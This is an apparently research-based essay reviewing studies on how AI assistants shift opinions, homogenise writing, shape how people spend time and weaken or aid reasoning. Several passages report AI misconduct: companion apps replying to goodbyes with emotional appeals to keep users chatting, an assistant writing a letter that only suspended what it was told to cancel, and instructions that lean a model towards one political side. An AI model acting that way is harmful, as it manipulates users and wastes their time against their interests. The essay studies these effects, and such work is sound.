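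When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated the gap in support between pro-life and pro-choice posts at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only the guideline on providing truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", made a significant difference to the gap. Adding it to the other three widened the gap by 20 percentage points. Without it, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

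The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, and the researchers classified which side each claim supported without checking whether it was true. Within those limits, this is good evidence that a single sentence can produce a lean towards one side. It also suggests that assistants don't all push the same way. Gemma tended to make posts more favourable to abortion, while Grok, doing a different job under X's instructions, favoured the other side. If platforms choose opposite instructions, their effects may partly cancel in the national average, while the views of each platform's users move further apart.

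### What the simulations assume

In the main simulations, each user either adopts the assistant for good or never uses it, and adopters have it edit everything they post. Nothing else reaches them, whether from television, family or events. We can get a rough idea of how much this matters by supposing that only some of what people read has passed through the assistant. With λ at 0.3 and the other numbers as before, the final shift would be:

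| Share of posts the assistant edits | Final shift in average opinion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.066 |
| 50% | 0.037 |
| 10% | 0.008 |

(This assumes that the edited posts are a random selection.)

If everybody stopped using the assistant, the average opinion in this simple version of the model would return to 0.45, because people never forget the opinion they started with. A round has no fixed length, so the model doesn't show whether the shift would take a week or a decade.

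Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which people with strong opinions use the assistant less, and people become less stubborn when their contacts disagree with them. The shift towards the assistant's side was larger when strong opinions reduced use more, and smaller when people became less stubborn more readily. Both results are surprising, because we would expect less use to mean less influence, and less stubborn people to move further. So we should be wary of relying on any single version of the model.

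Most importantly, these changes of opinion are simulated. Röttger and colleagues tested one step of the process, whether AI-assisted writing sways readers, by having 7,996 people read political paragraphs and report their opinions before and after. Paragraphs written with AI moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's side than paragraphs people wrote alone. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had distorted the writer most, and there was no detectable difference where it had distorted the writer little. So readers respond to what the assistant adds. But each paragraph moved readers towards whichever side it was on, and the study didn't measure whether those readers then influenced anyone else.

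### When an assistant brings people together

The model also keeps the network fixed, but in real life people choose whom to talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which 711 Americans discussed controversial topics in small chat groups over four three-minute rounds. After each round, people could stay, join another group or start a new one.

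Some participants had no help, while others saw suggested messages from GPT-4o, which they could send, edit or ignore. In one version, the researchers told GPT-4o to reinforce the user's position, even if that was divisive. In the other, they gave it the views of everyone in the group and told it to acknowledge other people's points and look for common ground.

The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which runs from −1 to 1. A high value means people mostly talk to those who agree with them. Segregation fell by 0.135 over the session with the conciliatory suggestions, and stayed level or rose slightly without help. Suggestions that reinforced people's own positions made no significant difference to segregation, but the average opinions of different groups moved further apart than without help.

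Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their opinion, so the groups changed mainly because people moved between them. An assistant can therefore affect a network without changing anyone's mind, by making it more or less pleasant to talk to people who disagree. Segregation did not fall when the conciliatory advice appeared on the screen without suggested messages.

Participants also varied in how much they used the assistant. Around a fifth ignored every suggestion, and most used suggestions for fewer than half of their messages. But the people who used the most suggestions also sent the most messages, so AI wrote between 37% and 45% of everything in the chats. Counting how many people use an assistant may therefore understate how much of a conversation it has written.

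The participants were strangers in a short experiment, and people can't leave a family or an office as easily as a chat room. Still, the result shows that AI in the middle of a conversation doesn't have to divide people. Whether it does depends partly on the instructions, as it did on X.

### Whether writing and ideas are becoming more alike

A shared assistant can also narrow the range of what people write or think of, even if it doesn't move the average. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays written with a model were less varied than essays people wrote alone. Anderson and colleagues found the same with ideas, even though each person felt more productive. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI made people's writing more uniform and influenced the views they expressed.

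*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced ideas that were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, a large effect by the usual conventions. Part of the reason may be that the AI's own ideas are less varied. In all five datasets that *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) examines, ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more alike than ideas from people. Newer models may produce more varied ideas.

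Röttger and colleagues found that AI versions of political writing made the writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident they sounded. This happened partly because AI changed weak writing the most. It raised the apparent confidence of the least confident-sounding writers by 18.3 points and that of the most confident-sounding by only 2.6. So some of the lost variety was differences in quality, which few people would miss.

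It is much harder to show that the public has begun to write more alike since ChatGPT appeared. Researchers usually compare the embeddings of many texts and treat a rise in average similarity as convergence. In August 2026 Fengming Liu used this method on 6 million comments from two political Reddit forums and reported that conservatives had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. Three months later Liu withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

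The similarity score depended on comment length. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 before levelling off, and the supposed break in the trend came at that point. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10. Average similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904, a drop eight times as large as the effect Liu had first reported, although the writers and topics were the same. When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the break disappeared.

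Liu and Shu found that the same mistake would be easy to make with Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on its technical sites scored as more similar after ChatGPT's release entirely because they had become longer. Of 31 studies that measure similarity with embeddings, 12 compare different periods, and Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of those 12 corrected for length.

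The experiments are less exposed to this problem because researchers randomly assign who gets AI. Liu and Shu reanalysed a well-known experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which people wrote short stories with or without an idea from AI. Seeing one AI idea made the stories better on average but also more similar to each other. Liu and Shu found this added similarity with all three embedding models they tried.

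AI can make writing more alike when everyone in a group uses it for the same task, but the best-corrected evidence from public websites shows no such effect yet. Both findings can be true, because most people on a forum may still write without AI, and those who use it bring their own questions and arguments. The website evidence also covers only two Reddit forums and a few Stack Exchange sites, so we can infer little from it about job applications or marketing plans, where people may rely on AI more.

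Some researchers expect the effect to grow. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, the psychologist Morteza Dehghani describes a loop in which text from today's assistants becomes part of what people read and share, and developers then train the next models on it. A colleague, Yalda Daryani, adds that the models mostly reflect the outlook of Western, wealthy and educated people, so other traditions would lose the most. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet measured the loop in a population.

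### What a group loses when everyone gets the same advice

Ten engineers are looking for the cause of a fault. Each has a 10% chance of finding it alone. If they search independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Now each of them asks an assistant that is right 20% of the time, and they all follow the same suggestion. Every engineer is twice as likely to be right as before, but they are right or wrong together, so the team's chance falls to 20%. They would do best to search alone first and then ask. If the assistant's errors were independent of theirs, the chance that somebody found the fault would be

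1 − (0.8 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 72%

The example is deliberately extreme, since engineers who use the same assistant would ask it different questions and reject some of its answers. The example applies to work where one good idea is enough, such as research, design or diagnosis. If ten clerks fill in the same form, variety has no value and they should all use the most accurate source.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result. When many organisations use the same algorithm to screen applicants, the overall quality of their choices can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods they would otherwise use. If it underrates a good applicant, every organisation makes the same mistake, whereas with varied methods another employer might spot it.

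Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss must be modest if firms choose rationally whether to adopt the shared tool. It also points out that a single system could combine the information in many different ones. In its simulations, such a pooled system hired the best candidates, a variety of separate systems did almost as well, and an ordinary shared system did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Both papers study choices from a fixed list of applicants, so they are less reassuring about the search for new ideas, where people who share an assistant may all fail to think of the best option.

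Consulting several assistants would help only if they disagreed often enough. In the experiments in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made more accurate decisions with advice from three AI advisers than from one, but five were no better than three. People mostly followed the advisers when they all agreed, but were more likely to reconsider when one dissented. Assistants from different companies often share biases, so a person who asks ChatGPT and then checks with Claude may mistake a shared bias for two independent opinions.

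## How assistants change the way people spend their time

People who use the same assistant get the same kinds of offers from it, as well as the same opinions. If the assistant nearly always ends its answers by proposing another draft, table or plan, and hardly ever suggests that the work is finished, it steers users towards spending more time on the work. Researchers have timed people working with and without AI and tested features that keep people chatting, but they have barely studied whether tendencies in an assistant's answers make people's work take longer.

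### Where the minutes go

A longer answer costs much less time than the half-hour of work that can follow an accepted offer, but the cost recurs with every reply. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on how talking to assistants affects people's values, the median first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) predicts that readers need about 0.233 seconds for each word of AI text. The difference between the longest and shortest replies is therefore

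(191 − 87) × 0.233 seconds ≈ 24 seconds

At 20 replies a day, that comes to about 8 minutes. The actual loss may be smaller, because many people skim and a fuller answer can save a follow-up question.

An assistant can also make a task larger. Someone who asks for a paragraph about parking may receive a draft of an entire travel policy, which they then have to finish or cut down.

Users have to check an assistant's replies, and the assistant's design affects how long they spend doing so. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who first answered clarifying questions from the assistant spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing its reply, compared with 81 seconds for people who got no questions. Those who answered questions spent less time on both correct and faulty replies, so misplaced confidence may explain some of the difference.

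Sometimes a colleague does the checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, which write and change programs with little supervision, code reviews took longer, more of the code needed revision and reviewers left more comments. A programmer in such a firm may be right to feel faster, because the reviewers are spending the extra time.

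Finally, people begin work that they would otherwise have skipped. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that somebody does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest (METR, 2026).

### The minutes in one office task

Suppose an administrator has to write a 400-word note about a new expenses policy. The assistant returns the note with 150 words of comments. It then offers to write a question-and-answer sheet, and later a slide, and the administrator accepts both. The reading time in this example uses the rate above, and the other times are invented.

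| Step | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Read the policy | 15 | 15 |
| Write the note, or ask for it | 35 | 5 |
| Read the answer | – | 2 |
| Check and correct the note | 10 | 18 |
| **Note finished** | **60** | **40** |
| Check and edit the question sheet | – | 12 |
| Check and edit the slide | – | 10 |
| **Total** | **60** | **62** |

The assistant saved 20 minutes on the note, even with the additional checking. The two extras then took 22 minutes, so the administrator spent 2 minutes more overall. If asked whether AI helped, the administrator will probably think of the note, where it did save time, and say that it saved a lot.

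Whether the last 22 minutes were wasted depends on how useful the extras were. A question sheet that prevents a dozen emails would save at least the 12 minutes it took. The slide would be wasted effort if nobody had planned a presentation. An assistant that offers both kinds of extra equally readily influences how people spend their time, because users who accept will on average do more than they needed to.

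### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known trial of AI and working time, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

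The programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI. Beforehand, they had predicted that it would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

Screen recordings show that when the programmers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. Checking and tidying the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add.

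The evidence that AI expanded programmers' tasks is mixed. Programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour of work when they could use AI, which may mean they did more than planned or just that the code was wordier. But those who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, so Becker and colleagues did not conclude that larger tasks caused the delay.

### What holds for current models

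The slowdown may have ended. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less among the new recruits (METR, 2026). The plausible ranges run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

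METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long they had spent on a task.

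Later evidence points to larger gains but comes from weaker methods. METR (2026) analysed coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The author regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because people choose to use AI on tasks that suit it.

Staff at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output there, though others at METR disagree. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models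 on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The estimate also measures the company's progress, which could double without any one task taking half as long.

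Current models very probably save experienced programmers time on many tasks. No randomised trial seems to have measured how much, and such trials are becoming harder to run because fewer people agree to work without AI. Nearly all the evidence is about software, so it may not apply to writing plans, reports and advice.

### Why a small waste of time can go uncorrected

People still misjudge their speed even when AI makes them faster. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more likely to respond.

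People can also underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which programmers finished a standard exercise 56% faster but guessed that they had gained about 35%. One reason for these errors may be that people judge time partly by effort. Some of the programmers in METR's first trial said that working with AI was less tiring, and easier work can seem quicker even when it takes longer.

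This matters for steering because people correct a waste of time only if they notice it. Imagine an assistant whose offers add 5% to a two-hour task, or 6 minutes. If the user feels that AI has saved them 20%, they have no reason to go looking for those 6 minutes. As with a slight lean in product recommendations, careful records would not reveal them quickly either. Suppose that task times typically vary by an hour either way, and the user compares *n* tasks done with the offers and *n* without. The typical error in the comparison is

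60 minutes × √(2 ÷ *n*)

They would need 800 tasks of each kind to bring the error down to 3 minutes, which is half the waste. Those tasks would take 3,200 hours, or nearly two years in a full-time job. Adjusting for how hard each task looked beforehand, as METR did, would shorten the test, but METR's estimate of the slowdown still ranged from 2% to 39% after 246 tasks. A company with millions of users could detect the same 5% waste much sooner if it could tell when a task was finished.

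### Do people work longer or take on more?

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing a technology company with 200 employees and interviewed staff more than 40 times. In an interview with Laura Counts of the university's business school, Ye says that employees took on work that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and so lost some of the natural breaks in their day. They also worked on several things at once, with AI running in the background.

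Most of the staff who took on extra work with AI had not been told to. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers' article, which mentions staff "reviving long-deferred tasks" because AI could handle them. People described prompting as exciting in the moment but, looking back over longer periods, sometimes said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye worries that managers will come to expect the extra output and that tired people will make more mistakes.

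The study describes in detail how work can expand, but it covers one company and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many hours AI added or whether staff would have become busier anyway. It also doesn't show that the assistants' suggestions caused the expansion. When work takes less time and effort, people have a reason to do more of it, even if the assistant never suggests it.

In a survey in *Evolving with AI* (2026), about 57% of programmers said AI had reduced the time they spent coding, and 82% felt more productive. In activity logs, AI users wrote more code than non-users, and their output grew faster. They may have used the time they saved to write more, though people who were going to write more anyway may also have been quicker to adopt AI.

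Doing more is good if the extra work is worth having. In METR's survey, the median estimates of how much more valuable people's work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, well below the threefold gain in speed. METR explains the difference with the example of a programmer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take 1 hour each, and code changes, which take 5 hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to 1 hour.

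| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes per day | 0.8 | 4 |

Without AI, the new day's work would take 4 + 20 = 24 hours, so the programmer seems to be three times as fast. But doing the old day's work with AI would take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours, so by that measure the programmer is only 1.67 times as fast. Under METR's assumption about how much the programmer values a mixture of the two, the true gain in value is 2.24 times, between these figures.

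The lower figure is a minimum only if people choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each. An assistant that keeps proposing one more code change could lead a programmer to make changes nobody needs, and the gain in value could then fall below 1.67. This is an inference, since METR did not test it.

### Appeals to stay when users say goodbye

The clearest experiments on prolonging conversations are about companion apps, which offer friendship or romance rather than help with a task. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used a language model to play the user in six popular apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified 200 replies to the goodbye from each app.

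| App | Replies that used an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37%. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others suggested the companion would suffer or hinted at something the user would miss out on.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five emotional appeals, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

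People who got an ordinary goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. The most effective appeal to stay was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people for 98 seconds and led them to send 3.6 messages. The other appeals kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Those who stayed didn't seem to be enjoying themselves. Curiosity best explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger helped explain why people answered the others. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

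An extra 82 seconds is not much, and the participants had just finished a conversation that the researchers paid them to have. In another experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, which is a risk for the company. The result is still relevant to ordinary assistants because the most effective message was also the mildest. It promised something more without making an emotional demand, much as a work assistant does when it ends with an offer. It is unknown whether such offers also prolong conversations at work.

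Companion apps don't necessarily become a habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued after the study ended, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), which reports the four-week trial of 981 people described earlier, likewise found that a more engaging voice had no significant effect on emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more reported worse outcomes, but loneliness or dependence may have led them to use it more.

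### Tests on general assistants

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, ran a randomised experiment with 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a general assistant that answers questions and produces images, videos, slides and reports. For 18 days, about half had a version with a warm, engaging manner, and the rest had one that was more concise and neutral. The underlying model was the same. Users of the warm version spent 10.6% more time with it and sent 24.2% more messages. They also produced 12.3% more files, so time per file hardly changed:

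1.106 ÷ 1.123 ≈ 0.98

The additional time was therefore useful if users needed the files, but the effect varied between users. In their first session, people who opened with a social message chatted for 16% more rounds when the assistant was warm, without producing significantly more files. People who came to explore a subject also chatted for 16% more rounds, but they produced 19% more files. The warm manner had no significant effect on the first session of people who came with a task, although they later returned for 12% more sessions.

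This comes closest to testing whether longer answers or offers of further help take up more of people's time. But the two versions differed in both tone and conciseness, so the effects of length and offers can't be separated from the effect of warmth. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied only the offers at the end of an answer, or only its length, and measured how long users took to finish their work. Such an experiment would also have to check the quality of the work, since a user who declines every offer might finish sooner but with a worse report.

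Response speed also affects how long people chat. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) studied visitors to compar:IA, a website for comparing chatbots, using delays caused by busy servers rather than by the questions people asked. When the first answers came more slowly, people asked fewer follow-up questions. A faster assistant could therefore save seconds on each answer while lengthening the conversation.

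Tests such as DarkBench check chatbots' output for manipulative behaviour. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) cites research showing that users mistake some of this behaviour for ordinary help. Yang's experiment with 360 participants shows how that can happen. When an assistant that had been told to cancel something wrote a letter that only suspended it, 75% of people sent the letter. Eleven of them said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, and in real life they would have had to do the job again.

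### Who gains from a longer conversation

A company that charges a monthly subscription earns the same amount however much the customer chats, but it pays for the computing power behind every reply, so it has a reason to keep conversations short. It also has a reason to bring customers back, because they renew subscriptions they use often. Li and colleagues, one of whom works for the company behind Agnes AI, advise firms to count conversations and useful results separately, because the assistant style that keeps users chatting longest may not be the one that creates the most value.

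Businesses often pay for each unit of text that a model reads or writes, so the supplier earns more from a longer answer or another round of revision. The customer sees the bill, though, and can switch to a cheaper supplier if the extra text is useless. Employees have less reason to care about a bill their employer pays, and the bill doesn't include the time they spend on the extra text.

Advertising gives companies the most direct incentive to prolong conversations, since longer conversations have room for more advertisements. OpenAI now has this incentive on the ChatGPT plans that carry advertisements. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps benefit from longer use whether they earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. Their audit suggests that an app's source of revenue doesn't determine how it behaves. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements,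 but PolyBuzz used emotional appeals more than four times as often as Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal commitment to public benefit, used none.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to optimise for engagement or reliance. This instruction is some evidence of what the developer wants, but human ratings and counts of return visits can still push a model towards both. Companies could provide better evidence from tests on their own users by publishing how long people took to finish a task alongside how long they stayed.

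## Whether relying on an assistant weakens a person's own reasoning

An assistant often saves people time by doing some of their thinking for them, which is a form of cognitive offloading. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish offloading from "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the machine's judgement with hardly any scrutiny. A person using a calculator still decides what to add up, whereas one who follows an assistant's advice on whether to take a job may have decided very little.

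The worry that assistants weaken reasoning consists of three claims:

1. People think less while an assistant is helping them.
2. Afterwards, they do worse without it than if they had never used it.
3. The loss lasts.

Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. A person may think less about a train timetable and lose nothing by it, and someone who struggles just after losing access to the tool may recover by the next morning.

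### Thinking less during the task

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and about 32% when it wasn't.

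Participants consulted the assistant on roughly half of the puzzles and accepted its wrong answers four times out of five. In a later experiment, the researchers paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. People can therefore scrutinise an assistant's answers more than they usually do, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

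Following an adviser who is usually right is sensible, even if it means thinking less. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out this explanation for relying on AI by asking questions their model nearly always got wrong. The questions were about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, each person was asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

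In the first experiment, people declined to answer, by saying "I don't know", 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, they declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. Access to AI also raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of questions they got right fell from 28% to 10%. In another experiment, people won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Those with AI still declined just 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

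Participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and stronger models often get most of those questions right. The participants' trust in the model may therefore have been reasonable, even though it misled them. The experiments more convincingly support a narrower claim, that having an answer available discourages people from asking whether they know enough to give one.

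Evidence from workplaces is weaker. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they used it at work. Those with more confidence in AI tended to apply less critical thinking to its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills applied more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). But people may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review of this research, adds that such survey answers describe people's experiences and do not demonstrate a loss of skill.

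Similar caution applies to *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from MIT. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, and found weaker connectivity between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the studies with small samples. The preprint's subtitle refers to an accumulation of "cognitive debt", but weaker connectivity during a task may only mean that people did less of the task themselves. Someone who had a friend write the essay would probably also show weaker connectivity, without having lost the ability to write.

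### Doing worse once the assistant is gone

In three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, Liu and colleagues tested how people handle problems after losing access to an AI assistant. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could ask it for the full answer. The others worked without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems, which they could skip.

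| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. This removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before they had access to AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

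Some of the remaining gap may come from missed practice. The control group had just done 11 fraction problems by themselves, so they may have improved while the others did not. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, and some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant.

Missed practice matters in jobs where people have to keep learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 programmers wrote two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

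The AI group averaged about 50% on the test. The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher out of 27. That is a gap of about 15 percentage points, though Anthropic reports 17 in its summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had run into more errors and learned to spot them by fixing them alone. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions for the assistant.

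*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss in an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions almost eliminated the harm.

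### Whether the loss lasts

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz in the same session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* concludes that neither these trials nor the school experiment establishes a lasting loss of skill. But Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting disadvantage. Most of the longer-term evidence, however, comes from studies without random assignment.

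Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare how results changed among those who had started and those who hadn't. After adoption, homework scores rose by 18% and time spent on homework fell by 30%. But scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores also fell by 18% in high school entrance exams and by 24% in college entrance exams, and the full drop emerged only after about two years.

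This is the best evidence that losses can accumulate, but students who turn to AI because they are losing interest in school might have done worse anyway. It also doesn't show whether students would recover if they stopped using AI.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) found a related pattern in records of online maths practice. After ChatGPT's release, students' accuracy on word problems in supervised tests fell from about 80% to 60%, according to FutureEd. Students did no worse on graphing problems, where AI was less useful. A general decline in maths skills, such as one caused by the pandemic, would probably have affected both kinds of problem.

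Relying on AI may keep students from acquiring a skill, and it could also cause experienced professionals to lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared camera examinations of the bowel that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after AI was introduced at their centres. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed the 1,443 examinations. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

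If AI caused the whole drop, using it left doctors about a fifth less likely to find adenomas in a patient when they worked without it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI. Once it was available, doctors may have used it more for certain patients, and those they examined without it may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could explain some of it. The study also covered only one image-analysis system, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

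### Trials in which people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, which suggests that some of the benefit lasted but could be due to chance.

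Students who had been allowed to use AI were also more likely to break the rules during the first test. The researchers estimate that the rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The average covers many kinds of AI tool, including tutors designed to withhold answers.

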